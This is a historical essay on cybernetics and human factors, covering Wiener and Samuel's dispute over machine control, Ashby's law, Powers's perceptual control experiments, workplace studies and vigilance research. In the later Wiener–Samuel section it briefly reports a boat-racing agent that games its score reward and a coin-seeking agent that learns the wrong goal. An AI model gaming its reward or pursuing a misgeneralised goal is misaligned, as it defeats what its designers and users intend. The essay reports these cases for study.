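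By this time, Wiener put most of the blame on people. He suspected that some welcomed automatic decisions because they wanted to escape responsibility, much as a firing squad gets some blank cartridges so that no soldier has to feel sure he killed anyone. In the 1964 U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he described the danger as essentially "intellectual laziness". He said machines would not declare war unless people created a setup in which they could. He wanted computers to work out what would happen if someone pushed the button, and especially when not to push it.

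### Ashby's law

An operator with early warning and plenty of time can still fail if they lack suitable responses. Ashby addressed this problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), where he used "variety" to mean the number of different possibilities in a set, such as the disturbances that may strike a system or the responses available to its regulator. According to his law of requisite variety, the variety of disturbances and the variety of responses together determine the minimum variety of outcomes.

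The table below has nine disturbances and three responses. Each cell gives the outcome, from a to i, when the operator meets that disturbance with that response.

| Disturbance | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | **a** |
| 3 | c | **a** | b |
| 4 | **d** | e | f |
| 5 | e | f | **d** |
| 6 | f | **d** | e |
| 7 | **g** | h | i |
| 8 | h | i | **g** |
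| 9 | i | **g** | h |

An operator who wants outcome a every time can get it by choosing the right response to disturbances 1, 2 and 3, but no response produces it for the other six. The best the operator can do is choose the cells in bold, which limit the outcomes to three: a, d and g.

No cleverer choice would help. Each outcome appears only once in any column, so a given response can bring about outcome a for one disturbance at most. Three responses can therefore bring it about for three disturbances at most, and the same is true of every other outcome. To cover nine disturbances, the operator needs at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes. In general,

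number of outcomes ≥ (number of disturbances) / (number of responses)

The law assumes that the same response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. Many real controls don't meet this condition. Switching off a power saw stops the blade whether the wood has jammed or a guard has come loose, so one response deals with many disturbances. If a response can produce the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the minimum number of different outcomes falls to the number of disturbances divided by the product of k and the number of responses. A stop switch is therefore a powerful control wherever stopping is safe. It is much less useful in an aircraft, because a pilot who shuts down the engines in flight still has to deal with the height, the speed and the original fault.

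The minimum also assumes that the operator knows which disturbance has occurred. Suppose a panel has three lamps, one for disturbances 1 to 3, one for 4 to 6 and one for 7 to 9. Whatever response the operator chooses for the first lamp, the outcome may be a, b or c, and across the three lamps all nine outcomes remain possible. If the panel is rewired so that one lamp covers disturbances 1, 4 and 7, another covers 2, 5 and 8, and the third covers 3, 6 and 9, the operator can respond with A, C and B respectively and reduce the outcomes to three. Both panels give the same amount of information, but only the second groups the disturbances by the response they require. Ashby's general point was that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel for information. This brings his law close to Wiener's remarks about ataxia.

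When an operator has too few responses to handle the disturbances, a designer can add controls or give the operator more time. An operator with three responses who can act twice before the outcome is fixed has 3 × 3 = 9 sequences of responses, which may be enough to bring all nine disturbances to one outcome if the sequences have suitably different effects. Slowing a machine down can thus make up for a shortage of controls. A computer can also supply the needed variety, as McCandlish's subroutines did. The operator then has fewer disturbances to answer, but a subroutine may itself do something unintended and create new ones.

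The alternative is to reduce what reaches the operator. Ashby's example from nature was the tortoise, whose shell keeps a great variety of blows and bites from disturbing it much. The railway signals that Fitts's group admired similarly spare the people who run trains from having to work out a response to a collision course. But a shell protects only against attacks it is strong enough to resist.

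The law of requisite variety applies only to disturbances that affect the outcomes someone cares about, and a person may care about very few outcomes. It therefore doesn't prove that people cannot control anything more complicated than themselves. A passenger in a lift, for example, wants to arrive at the right floor and doesn't need a separate response to every change in the motor's current. The law does rule out the common hope that one attentive person with a few buttons can oversee a system and keep it on course against any disturbance.

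### Samuel's reply

In his 1960 article, Wiener also wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, and supposed that the slave must often have ended up directing the master. He thought machines would likewise come closer to dominating people as they became more capable.

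Samuel, who had written the program on which much of Wiener's case rested, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passages that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, only what people have put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel argued that anyone who thought otherwise must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion.

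This is a strong answer to the comparison with slavery. The Greek had his own purposes before anyone enslaved him, and he could use his intelligence to serve them. Samuel's program had no prior purposes, and if it sacrificed a piece, it did so because that raised a score Samuel had programmed it to raise.

In *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) reports Samuel's explanation that the program beat him without using any technique that people could not know. It had a perfect memory and enormous speed, and in a few seconds it could make a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Samuel expected programs that would rewrite their own rules and machines that would design more powerful machines, but somebody would first have to show them how. He thought that teaching a machine to be intelligent took more understanding than the machine would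 display. People would therefore keep control of such machines, because they could not build them without first learning enough to control them.

Samuel allowed one exception. People might someday build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that the parts alone would cost more than a billion billion dollars, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. But by his own figures, ten billion cells with 10,000 connections each would cost about one trillion dollars, a million times less. He also noted that a useful imitation might need far fewer cells.

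Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he had not changed his mind by 1981. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a 1952 paper by Wiener, praising its level-headed view of computers and complaining that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good.

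Computers had done real good, and Samuel was entitled to count that against Wiener's talk of catastrophe. But Wiener's warning was about machines that had the wrong purpose and that nobody could interrupt, so two decades of useful computers test it only to the extent that some of them were machines of that kind. Samuel also weakened the case for calm in the same comments by explaining that Wiener had felt safe in 1952 partly because computers were so bulky and simple compared with the brain, and that chips with a million circuit elements were now closing the gap. In one draft, Samuel (1981) feared that these developments would have made Wiener's obsession worse.

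### What the reply leaves standing

Wiener and Samuel disagreed about whether a machine can be original and whether it can have a will. Most of Wiener's argument doesn't depend on either, since a bottle factory can ruin its owner without having a will. Samuel's explanation of how his program won also supports Wiener's premise about speed, because nobody can check in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years.

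Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions fits Wiener's war game rather well. Suppose a programmer defines victory as destroying more of the enemy's forces than one's own side loses. A plan that destroys both countries, with slightly heavier losses for the enemy, follows from that definition by rules the programmer supplied. The machine has added no intention of its own, but the programmer wanted something else. Samuel is therefore right that the machine's intentions come from the programmer's instructions, though they may not match what the programmer wanted.

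Others in the 1960s worried about the same gap in time, though they had no interest in a machine's will. Burck summarises an article in *Science* by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who feared that military computers would react so quickly that the people nominally making the judgments would have no time to make them. Burck thought the warning one-sided. He wrote that military experts were already studying the problem and that a company that left its decisions to a machine would lose out to smarter competitors. Competition usually punishes bad decisions only after the losses have appeared, though, and it can also push companies to decide faster.

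Later machines have proved Wiener right about originality. In 1960 some of his friends expected chess programs to reach master level within 10 to 25 years, and the program Belle did so in 1983. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from little more than the rules, and then beat one of the strongest programs built with human chess knowledge. Its designers did not need to understand chess better than AlphaZero played it. One can still say that they put in everything that came out, but only in the sense that they put in a way of learning.

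Samuel was confident that people would keep control mainly because he expected they would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. That reason is undermined now that engineers can train a network with billions of adjustable weights, read every one, and still be unable to explain most of what it does. Wiener had already noticed this loss of understanding in a checkers program with a few weights, and it has become much more severe.

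Learning systems have also borne out his point about literal purposes. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for the game's score. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it outscored human players by about 20 per cent on average. This nominal victory on points was harmless, and anyone watching the screen could see the mistake.

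Nobody has settled the question of will, partly because people disagree about what counts as will. Newell and Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence whom Burck also interviewed for his article, accepted the second half of Samuel's dilemma and held that people are no less determined than computers. But experiments have cast doubt on Samuel's narrower claim that a machine's apparent intentions always come from the programmer. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program they had rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game. During training, the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved it, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. They had rewarded the program for reaching the coin, as they intended, but it had learned to do something else that earned the same reward in training. Wiener told designers to make sure they put the right purpose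 into a machine. If the machine learns, they also have to find out which purpose it has picked up, and they may not be able to tell until its circumstances change.

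## People pursue purposes of their own and cannot be designed like parts

In a tracking experiment, the experimenter tells the person what to aim for. McRuer and Krendel's pilots kept the error near zero because someone had asked them to, and the crossover model assumes such an instruction. People at work also have aims that no designer gave them. From the 1950s onward, people with very different backgrounds found reasons to doubt that a designer can treat an operator as a part. William Powers, a physicist, argued from control theory itself. Researchers who studied air-defence crews and coal miners saw groups rearrange work that others had planned for them. Robert Boguslaw, a sociologist who had worked in the system-design industry, thought designers were deciding who would have power over whom.

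### Controlling a perception

A driver in gusty wind adjusts the steering wheel with every gust and may hardly notice doing so, while the view of the lane ahead stays much the same. Building on this kind of observation, Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960) argued in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* that people act to keep what they perceive close to what they want to perceive, so their actions vary with whatever would disturb that perception.

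The basic unit of the theory is a feedback loop. A sensor turns something in the environment into a signal f. A comparator subtracts f from a reference signal r, which specifies the wanted value, and the difference drives an output that acts on the environment until f is close to r. An automatic pilot has the same parts, but someone sets its r with a dial. In a person, according to the theory, a higher-level loop sets r for the loop below it, so the higher loop's output "is not a muscular force, but a goal". When a person drives, one loop moves the arms until the wheel feels turned as far as it should be. A second loop sets how far that is, based on where the car is in the lane, and a third may have set which lane to use because the driver wants the next exit.

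Powers and his co-authors considered only the steady state and ignored the delays that pilot researchers measured. Their reference list describes a 1954 report on pilots by Krendel and a colleague as "a good example of what we are not trying to accomplish". They also assumed that the whole hierarchy is stable, because people visibly are. They wrote that if they had to design such a system themselves, "we would give up right here". Assuming stability is a fair way to describe people who are coping, but it means the theory cannot predict when someone will lose control of an aircraft.

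### When a measured response describes the machine

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, drew a consequence that matters to anyone who measures operators. Suppose a person moves a handle by an amount o, and a disturbance d also moves the cursor on a screen. The cursor's position p is the sum of the two effects:

p = k·o + d

Here k is how far the cursor moves for each unit of handle movement, which is a property of the machine. The person wants the cursor at p* and moves the handle in proportion to the gap:

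o = G·(p* − p)

G is the person's gain. Substituting the first equation into the second and solving for o gives

o = [kG/(1 + kG)] · (p* − d)/k

The product kG is the loop gain, which measures how strongly the whole loop corrects an error. Powers estimated it at 30 or more for most practised people. The fraction in square brackets is then at least 30/31, and leaving it out changes the answer by only about 3 per cent:

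o ≈ (p* − d)/k

Doubling the machine's k halves the handle movement, but doubling the person's gain, G, raises it by less than 2 per cent. A plot of the handle movement against the disturbance would be a precise straight line with a slope of −1/k. The slope describes the machine, though a psychologist might take the line for a law of human behaviour.

The same holds when the machine's response is nonlinear. If the handle moves the cursor by g(o) and a disturbance moves it by d, a person who keeps the cursor at p* must make g(o) equal to p* − d. As long as the person corrects strongly enough, the handle therefore follows the inverse of the machine's response, o = g⁻¹(p* − d), regardless of how the person's nervous system works. Powers called it a "behavioral illusion" to mistake this relation for a property of the person.

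He demonstrated it with practised people who used a control stick to try to keep a short bar of light level with a row of dots. A computer added a slowly changing random signal to the effect of the stick. The person could see the bar but not the random signal. In a typical one-minute run, the bar strayed from its place by about 2 per cent of full scale, and the stick's movement was almost a mirror image of the hidden signal, with a correlation normally above 0.99. The correlation between the stick and the bar, which was the person's only guide, was normally below 0.1.

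Powers then changed the machine so that the stick's effect was A·o + B·o³, with three times as much effect per unit of movement at the edges as near the centre. Most people noticed nothing and kept the bar as steady as before, but the apparent law relating disturbance to response changed. Suppose A = 1, B = 2 and the stick can move one unit each way. Cancelling a disturbance of 0.3 takes a movement of about 0.26, and cancelling a disturbance of 3 takes a movement of 1, so a disturbance ten times as large produces less than four times the response. Someone who did not know about the program might conclude that people respond weakly to large disturbances, but the curve came entirely from the computer.

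In a harder version, the stick worked backwards near the centre. People jumped across that region to the next place where they could keep the bar steady. A few complained that the stick was broken, then performed as well as anyone else.

### Finding out what someone wants

In these experiments, the experimenter still set the goal. Powers next showed people four bars, each with its own hidden disturbance. The stick moved all four at once, two up and two down, and each person chose one bar to hold steady. Someone watching only the stick could not tell which bar the person had chosen, because every movement affected all four.

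The amount each bar moves shows which one the person has chosen to control. If the stick's movements were unrelated to a bar's disturbance, the variance of the bar's position would be the sum of the variances each produces alone. Over long runs, the other three bars moved roughly that much, and the chosen one moved far less. Powers checked this by covering bars with a strip of cardboard. The person lost control of the chosen bar when it was covered, but covering the others had no effect. People could also hold the gap between two bars constant or keep three bars in a straight line. Powers counted at least 16 such possibilities. The apparatus permitted all of them, so it could not explain which one a person would pursue.

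*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) credits his theory with inspiring interface techniques by John Williamson and Roderick Murray-Smith. In their scheme, the computer disturbs several objects on a screen and infers that the user wants the one they hold steady.

Powers thought that his theory also limited how far people can control each other. In a 1973 article in *Science*, Powers expressed serious doubt that some human beings could ultimately condition others with rewards. His reasoning is easiest to follow with an animal that gets one food pellet for every n presses of a lever. If it wants q* pellets an hour and the experimenter gives it q pellets an hour free, it should press

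n·(q* − q) times an hour

An animal that wants ten pellets an hour and has to press 20 times for each will press 200 times an hour. If the experimenter requires 40 presses per pellet, it will press 400 times. If it gets ten free pellets an hour, it stops pressing. The reward works only because of what the animal already wants. Powers noted that this pattern breaks down when the schedule is very demanding.

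But an experimenter who also controls the food supply can get 400 presses out of the animal. Having purposes of one's own is therefore weak protection against control, because someone who knows what a person wants also knows what to withhold.

### What a control engineer could answer

Powers acknowledged that control engineers already knew the loop hides the person's response. McRuer and Krendel had warned in 1974 that a careless analyst can end up with the inverse of the machine's formula, and Wingrove (1971) had measured how serious the problem was in *Comparison of Methods for Identifying Pilot Describing Functions from Closed-Loop Operating Records*. He simulated a pilot with a known formula and tried to recover that formula from the records. All three of his methods came close when there was a moderate outside disturbance, but without one the estimates drifted towards the negative inverse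 of the machine's formula. He could reduce the drift by allowing for the pilot's delay and restricting the form of the pilot's formula.

An engineer could also point out that pilot researchers compare the stick with the error, whereas the illusion comes from comparing it with the disturbance. If k is 1 and G is 30, a disturbance of 31 units leaves the cursor one unit off target and moves the stick 30 units the other way. Dividing 30 by 1 gives the person's gain. But the error is so small that slight unsteadiness in the hand can swamp it. Engineers therefore use a known disturbance and keep only the parts of the error and the stick movement that correlate with it.

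The near-zero correlation between the stick and the bar is less strange than Powers made it sound. He wrote that in such cases "the very basis of experimental psychology breaks down". But his data suggested that the stick followed the accumulated error, as McRuer and Krendel had found with a machine that moves in proportion to the stick. If E is the running total of the error e, the average of E·e over a run of length T is

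[E(T)² − E(0)²]/(2T)

As long as E stays within limits, this shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. A quantity and its running total can therefore be uncorrelated even when one completely determines the other. An experimenter who relied on simple correlation would miss the connection, but an engineer who analysed how the signals are related over time would find it.

The illusion also depends on a high loop gain, which people achieve only when the disturbance is slow. Powers limited his disturbance to about 0.2 cycles a second (1.3 radians a second), well below the crossover frequencies of 3 to 5 radians a second that the 1965 Air Force study measured. At crossover the loop gain is 1 by definition, so the person's own gain and delay strongly affect the result. Powers acknowledged that he was working at lower frequencies than the engineers and that his equations would not help them design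 anything.

Powers's criticism applies mainly to psychologists who plot responses against stimuli. John Flach, who worked on manual control, accepted part of it in *Control with an Eye for Perception*. He agreed that researchers often confuse intentions with disturbances by calling both "inputs". He also thought they should have expected the regularity in the crossover model. Still, Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017) reported in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* that models built on Powers's theory had consistent parameters that differed from person to person.

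The engineers have less to say about purpose. Powers pointed out that a pilot may hold the artificial horizon above its centre mark to lose height. A display that counts this as error records only a departure from what the experimenter wanted. The experimenter deals with this in the laboratory by repeating the instructions, but an operator at work may have a good reason for the departure.

### Crews that changed their own procedures

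*Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory* (Chapman, 1957) reports that analysts who predicted how well a weapon system would perform usually allowed for its crew with a "degradation factor", a number that lowered the prediction. RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, set up a laboratory to find out what crews actually did. Documents from the System Development Corporation (SDC) date the laboratory's founding to May 1951 and list its first staff as three psychologists, John Kennedy, W. C. Biel and Robert Chapman, and a mathematician, Allen Newell.

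Between 1952 and 1954 the experimenters built a working replica of part of the air-defence network and ran four experiments in it. Each experiment used about forty men for six weeks. A computer prepared the radar information in advance, and the staff worked out by hand what happened when a fighter met a bomber. The crews were as free to change their methods as a real crew. The experimenters made the task harder in stages and told each crew how it had done.

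By the end, Chapman reported, crews could handle several times their original load. They had learned to tell important information from unimportant and to take short cuts in processing it. This can raise capacity without anyone working faster. Suppose a full report on an aircraft takes 30 seconds, so one man can process 120 an hour. If he learns that only a quarter of the aircraft could be hostile and spends five seconds on each of the others, the average falls to 11.25 seconds and he can process 320 an hour. An analyst who had measured his capacity in the first week and treated it as fixed would have underestimated it by a factor of nearly three.

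The drawback of the short cut is that a bomber that looks like an airliner now gets five seconds instead of 30. Whether the short cut is worthwhile depends on how often the operator misjudges an aircraft and how much a missed bomber matters, and the number of aircraft he processes doesn't measure either of these.

Chapman attributed the improvement to realistic practice and knowledge of results, but his figures do not separate the effects of the two. The historical study *Simulating Systems Expertise* describes how RAND's psychologists struggled to stay detached because the simulation needed their constant intervention. Some of the adaptation may therefore have come from the psychologists.

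The Air Force was impressed enough to ask RAND for a training programme for its Air Defense Command. The programme, which SDC later took over, used the same method of simulated attacks and reports on the results. In *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* (1959), the four researchers concluded that complex systems would perform as hoped only if designers and managers left them room to change. They proposed "harnessing the learning ability of men in organizations" and wanted to understand how organisations adapt so that the process "can be used and controlled".

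The experiments are good evidence that a designer cannot expect to choose a crew's best methods in advance. They are much weaker evidence that crews resist other people's goals. The men found their own way of defending the airspace, but the Air Force had given them that task, and Chapman thought the method would work only if the men could be motivated to seek the system's goal.

### The same coal face, organised differently

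Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London reached a similar conclusion about methods by studying work where the workers' interests were harder to ignore. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described how mechanisation had changed British coal mining. Small groups of miners had once done the whole job of getting coal, choosing their own workmates and sharing the pay. Under the longwall method, a team of about forty worked along a single long face served by a conveyor. Managers divided the work into separate tasks across three shifts, and most men did only one task. If one shift left the roof badly supported or the conveyor in the wrong place, the next shift suffered, and nobody in the team was responsible for the whole cycle.

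Some pits organised the same work under a "composite" system, in which miners exchanged tasks, shared a common payment, and took up the work wherever the previous shift had left it. *Organizational Choice* (1963), by Trist and three colleagues, compared a composite face with a conventional one that used similar equipment in similar coal. The composite face produced 95 per cent of its estimated potential output and the conventional one 78 per cent. Men on the composite face missed about 8 per cent of their shifts, compared with 20 per cent on the conventional face.

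This is a large difference for a change that required no new machinery. But it comes from comparing two coal faces, and the men were not randomly assigned to them. Pay changed along with the division of labour, so the figures do not separate the effect of letting miners organise themselves from the effect of paying them for a common result.

Drawing on such studies, Fred Emery and Trist described workplaces as sociotechnical systems and argued that designers should plan their machinery and social organisation together, because the equipment that is best on technical grounds alone may force people into a bad way of working. In function allocation, the Navy's designers decided who did what during design, one function at a time, whereas the composite miners divided the work among themselves and could change the arrangement when a man was absent or the roof was bad.

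### Who decides what the system is for

Boguslaw had worked at SDC and knew the RAND tradition from the inside. The utopians in his book *The New Utopians* (Boguslaw, 1965) are system designers. Like earlier utopians, they plan a whole small society, but they do it with computers and flow charts and seldom think of it as politics. One method he described builds a system from "operating units", which may be people or machines as long as they perform in ways the designer knows and can rely on. He remarked with some irony that human units tire, fall ill, forget things and, worst of all for a building material, sometimes try to redesign the system themselves. RAND's crews and the composite miners had both redesigned the systems they worked in.

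His main concern was power. A designer who decides which situations a system will distinguish, and which responses it will accept, also decides what the people who use it can do. Nobody needs to give an order. Suppose a clerk must deal with 60 applications an hour on a computer terminal. The designer has made approval quick, at half a minute, while a refusal requires a form that takes three minutes. If the clerk refuses r applications, the hour's work takes

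0.5·(60 − r) + 3r = 30 + 2.5r minutes

The total reaches 60 minutes when r is 12, so the clerk cannot refuse more than a fifth of the applications, however many deserve it. No rule sets that limit, and the designer may never have noticed setting it. An applicant unfairly refused could at least complain about a rule, but a neighbour harmed by a wrongful approval would have trouble finding anyone who had decided on it.

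In a 1972 passage included in Kuhns's *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, Marshall McLuhan and Barrington Nevitt described the new utopians as wanting to reduce both the number of people in their systems and "the scope of responsibility" of those who remain. These changes are separate, since an office may keep the same number of clerks after installing terminals but leave them all with less to decide.

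Ben Seligman (1966) went further, accusing a "new breed of utopians" of seeking control over others and ignoring the human consequences because all they wanted was reliability. People are notoriously unreliable, he wrote, and "perhaps that is man's salvation". This is hard to accept without qualification, because an unreliable air traffic controller can endanger passengers, who deserve as much consideration as controllers do.

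Human engineers had a strong reply to Seligman in their own record. The shaped wheel and flap controls had spared crews both the accidents and the blame. In 1947 Fitts and Richard Jones analysed 460 mistakes that pilots had made with their controls, in a report whose title put "pilot error" in quotation marks. This work did not require a theory of pilots' goals in life. Powers himself conceded that his complaints about mislabelled diagrams have no practical importance for someone who wants to keep pilots from flying into the ground.

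The reply is less effective against Boguslaw. Pilots, the air force and the designer all wanted the wheels to stay down, so a better knob served everyone. The clerk, the office manager and the applicants may want different things from the terminal. A designer who makes it easy to read and comfortable to use must still decide how long a refusal should take. Knowing what people can do helps the designer predict the effect of that choice, but doesn't settle whose interests it should serve.

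### Variability as a fault or an asset

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, updated several of these objections. They use "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem it addresses larger, a sense they take from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's work on automation. They argue that human factors, as human engineering is now called, still treats people as machine parts and their variability as a defect. The field tries to reduce that variability through training, procedures, design and automation, but in their view each of these works only because people vary what they do.

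Their explanation rests on the difference between work as someone imagines it and work as people actually do it. A procedure describes imagined work, and real conditions always differ from it somewhat, so people have to adapt. Their example is a 1996 study by Richard Cook and David Woods of anaesthetists and technicians who received new equipment for monitoring heart patients. The display did not suit rapid changes in blood pressure, so the technicians made it work by finishing the design themselves. Before each operation, they plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors and rearranged the screen. They did this so regularly that they began to call the result the "normal" screen.

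Hollnagel and Dekker also give a technical version of Boguslaw's point about the designer's power. A computer program can be described as a set of states, with rules that determine the next state from the current one and the input. The rules cover only the inputs the designer foresaw. If a user responds in some other way, the program does nothing, falls back to a default or misreads the response. For the whole system to work, the designer has to assume that the user will also choose from a fixed list, and a menu on a screen restricts the user to that list.

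Hollnagel and Dekker's account of the field's history is somewhat unfair. The Fitts list includes judgment, improvisation and the use of flexible procedures among human strengths, much the same abilities they want designers to value, yet they write that comparisons between people and machines rarely favoured people. They also present human engineering as an attempt, from the start, to make people perform more like machines, although they acknowledge elsewhere in the same paper that it arose from the idea of changing machines to suit people.

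Hollnagel and Dekker's most serious example is the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software pushed the aircraft's nose down and contributed to two fatal crashes. Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training, and the pilots did not know the software existed. Hollnagel and Dekker rightly say that this denied the crews a chance to extend their abilities. But the example also supports two of the methods they criticise, because the remedy would have included more training and a better procedure.

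The difficulty is that "variability" covers two things with opposite effects. A person may respond differently because the situation is different, which is indispensable by Ashby's law, or respond differently when the situation is the same, which is only noise. An operator who chose among Ashby's three responses at random would show as much variety as a skilled one but control nothing.

Powers's experiments suggest a way to tell whether staff who depart from a procedure are compensating for something the designer missed or need help. His subjects moved the stick constantly, and almost all of that movement matched the hidden disturbance, while the bar stayed within about 2 per cent of its place. A researcher could look for the same pattern in an operating theatre. Counting the departures would not be enough, so the researcher would record what staff did differently each time, what was different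 about the patient or the equipment, and whether the result stayed within safe limits. If the departures follow the conditions and the results stay steady, the staff are compensating. They need help if the departures are unrelated to the conditions and the results vary widely.

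## Can a person watch an automatic system and notice when it fails?

Powers's subjects kept a bar level by moving a stick almost continuously. An operator watching an automatic system makes no such adjustments, because the system keeps its own variables in range. The operator has to notice when it stops doing so.

Engineers who described the pilot with equations treated watching as another task with a measurable load, which a designer can calculate from how often the operator must look at each instrument and how long each look takes. Those who thought of people and machines as partners doubted that a person should have this job at all. Jordan wanted every job to keep the operator motivated and practised, and watching a reliable machine does neither. In 1951, Fitts's group had already expressed distrust of systems in which the equipment did everything and people stood by. The two views differ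 most about an operator who has very little to watch, because that operator should miss almost nothing if only load matters.

### Two hours at the clock

During the war, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator on anti-submarine patrol could search a screen before he began to miss signals. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist in the Cambridge group, built a laboratory version of the job and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Vigilance is sustained watching for rare signals.

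The observer sat alone for two hours in front of a blank white clock face. A pointer moved around it in small steps, one per second. The observer had to press a key whenever the pointer moved twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times each half-hour at irregular intervals, or about once in every 150 steps.

| Half-hour | Signals detected |
|---|---|
| First | 84% |
| Second | 74% |
| Third | 73% |
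| Fourth | 72% |

Observers missed about two of the 12 signals in the first half-hour and more than three in the last. Most of the loss came early, which suggested shorter watches. When two people took turns every half-hour, detection stayed close to its starting level. A telephone message in the middle of the watch, asking the observer to do even better, also restored performance for a while. So did telling observers over a loudspeaker whether each response was right and when they had missed a signal.

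The last remedy is hard to use outside the laboratory. Mackworth could tell observers about a missed signal because he had arranged it. An aircraft crew relies on its radar operator to find submarines, so usually nobody else knows when the operator has missed one. A supervisor can insert artificial signals, as airports now do by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage, but can then give feedback only on those signals.

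Some researchers doubted that the clock resembled any real job. A. W. Kibler argued in 1965 that operators in modern aerospace systems watched several complex displays and seldom had to wait for one faint, brief event. This is a fair objection to applying Mackworth's percentages to a control room. Even so, his observers missed about a quarter of the signals when they had only one thing to watch and could see it clearly.

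### Seeing less or answering less

An observer may press the key less often because the long step has become harder to tell from a short one, or because they now want to be surer before pressing. A count of detections cannot separate these explanations. In the 1960s psychologists tried to separate them with signal detection theory, which they had borrowed from radar engineering.

The theory assumes that every step of the pointer gives the observer some evidence, which varies randomly. Long steps give more on average, but the two ranges overlap. The observer sets a criterion and presses the key whenever the evidence exceeds it. Two rates then matter: hits, H, the proportion of long steps that the observer reports, and false alarms, F, the proportion of ordinary steps that the observer reports by mistake. If z turns a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations,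 then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½·[z(H) + z(F)]

A fall in d′ means the observer is worse at telling signals from noise. A rise in c means the observer has become more cautious about reporting a signal, so hits and false alarms should both fall.

In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory at Cambridge reported that their observers' sensitivity, or ability to tell signals from non-signals, held steady during a watch, but that the observers came to need stronger evidence before reporting a signal. The same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported that sensitivity fell in a different visual task.

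The dispute was hard to settle because the two explanations can predict almost the same number of false alarms. Suppose hits fall from 84 to 72 per cent, as they did on the clock, and the observer starts with one false alarm in every thousand ordinary steps. If only the criterion has changed, false alarms should fall to about one in 4,300. A half-hour contains 1,788 ordinary steps, so the observer would go from 1.8 false alarms to 0.4. If only sensitivity has changed, and the criterion for "yes" stays fixed relative to the ordinary steps, the observer would still make 1.8.

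Growing caution can also be sensible. When one step in 150 is a signal and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an observer makes the fewest mistakes by pressing only if the evidence favours a long step by more than 149 to 1. Someone who has practised with frequent signals will start with a criterion that is too low and raise it after learning how rare the signals are. W. P. Colquhoun and Alan Baddeley found in 1964 that practice with frequent signals made the later decline steeper, so part of what looks like failing attention is learning. But a missed submarine does far more harm than a false alarm, so a criterion that minimizes the number of mistakes may be a very bad one for the ship.

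Later work found evidence of both lower sensitivity and greater caution. Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979 that sensitivity fell mainly when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. Mackworth's clock had both features. In 2016 David Thomson and colleagues objected that many reported losses of sensitivity could be illusory. When observers already raise almost no false alarms, more caution can reduce only their hits, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani (2021) then varied the strength of the signals and found evidence of greater caution, lower sensitivity and lapses in which the observer missed even strong signals.

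A supervisor can lower an observer's criterion for reporting a signal by raising the penalty for a miss or by inserting more signals, but this also increases false alarms. Neither measure helps an observer whose attention has lapsed.

### Attention as a single channel

Mackworth measured how well people watch one display for a long time. A pilot or plant operator has many displays, and a designer needs to know how many one person can watch. John Senders had worked on this question since the early 1950s. He set out a model in a 1964 article and developed it at Bolt Beranek and Newman. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966).

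They assume that a person attends to one thing at a time. After looking at a dial, the observer becomes steadily less certain where its needle is, because the needle moves and the observer forgets. When the uncertainty reaches some level, the observer has to look again.

A theorem from communication engineering gives the rate. If a signal contains no frequencies above W cycles a second, anyone who reads it at least 2W times a second can reconstruct it completely. A needle that swings up to once every five seconds has a W of 0.2 and needs a look every 2.5 seconds. If each glance takes D seconds, including the time to move the eyes, the dial takes up 2W·D of the observer's time. For a whole panel,

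load = sum of 2W·D over all the dials

Suppose the bandwidths of the instruments on a panel add up to 1.0 cycle a second and each glance takes 0.4 seconds. Watching them takes 2 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.8, or 80 per cent, of the observer's time. Adding an instrument with a bandwidth of 0.3 cycles a second raises this to 2 × 1.3 × 0.4 = 1.04, or 104 per cent, which is more time than the observer has. A designer can work this out before anyone builds the panel.

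More exact readings take longer. Senders and colleagues write the glance time as

D = K·log₂(A/E) + C

where A is the typical size of the needle's movement, E is the error the observer may make in reading it, and C covers the eye movement. They take K to be about 0.2 seconds. Halving the permitted error therefore adds 0.2 seconds to every glance, which would raise the load of the first panel from 80 to 120 per cent.

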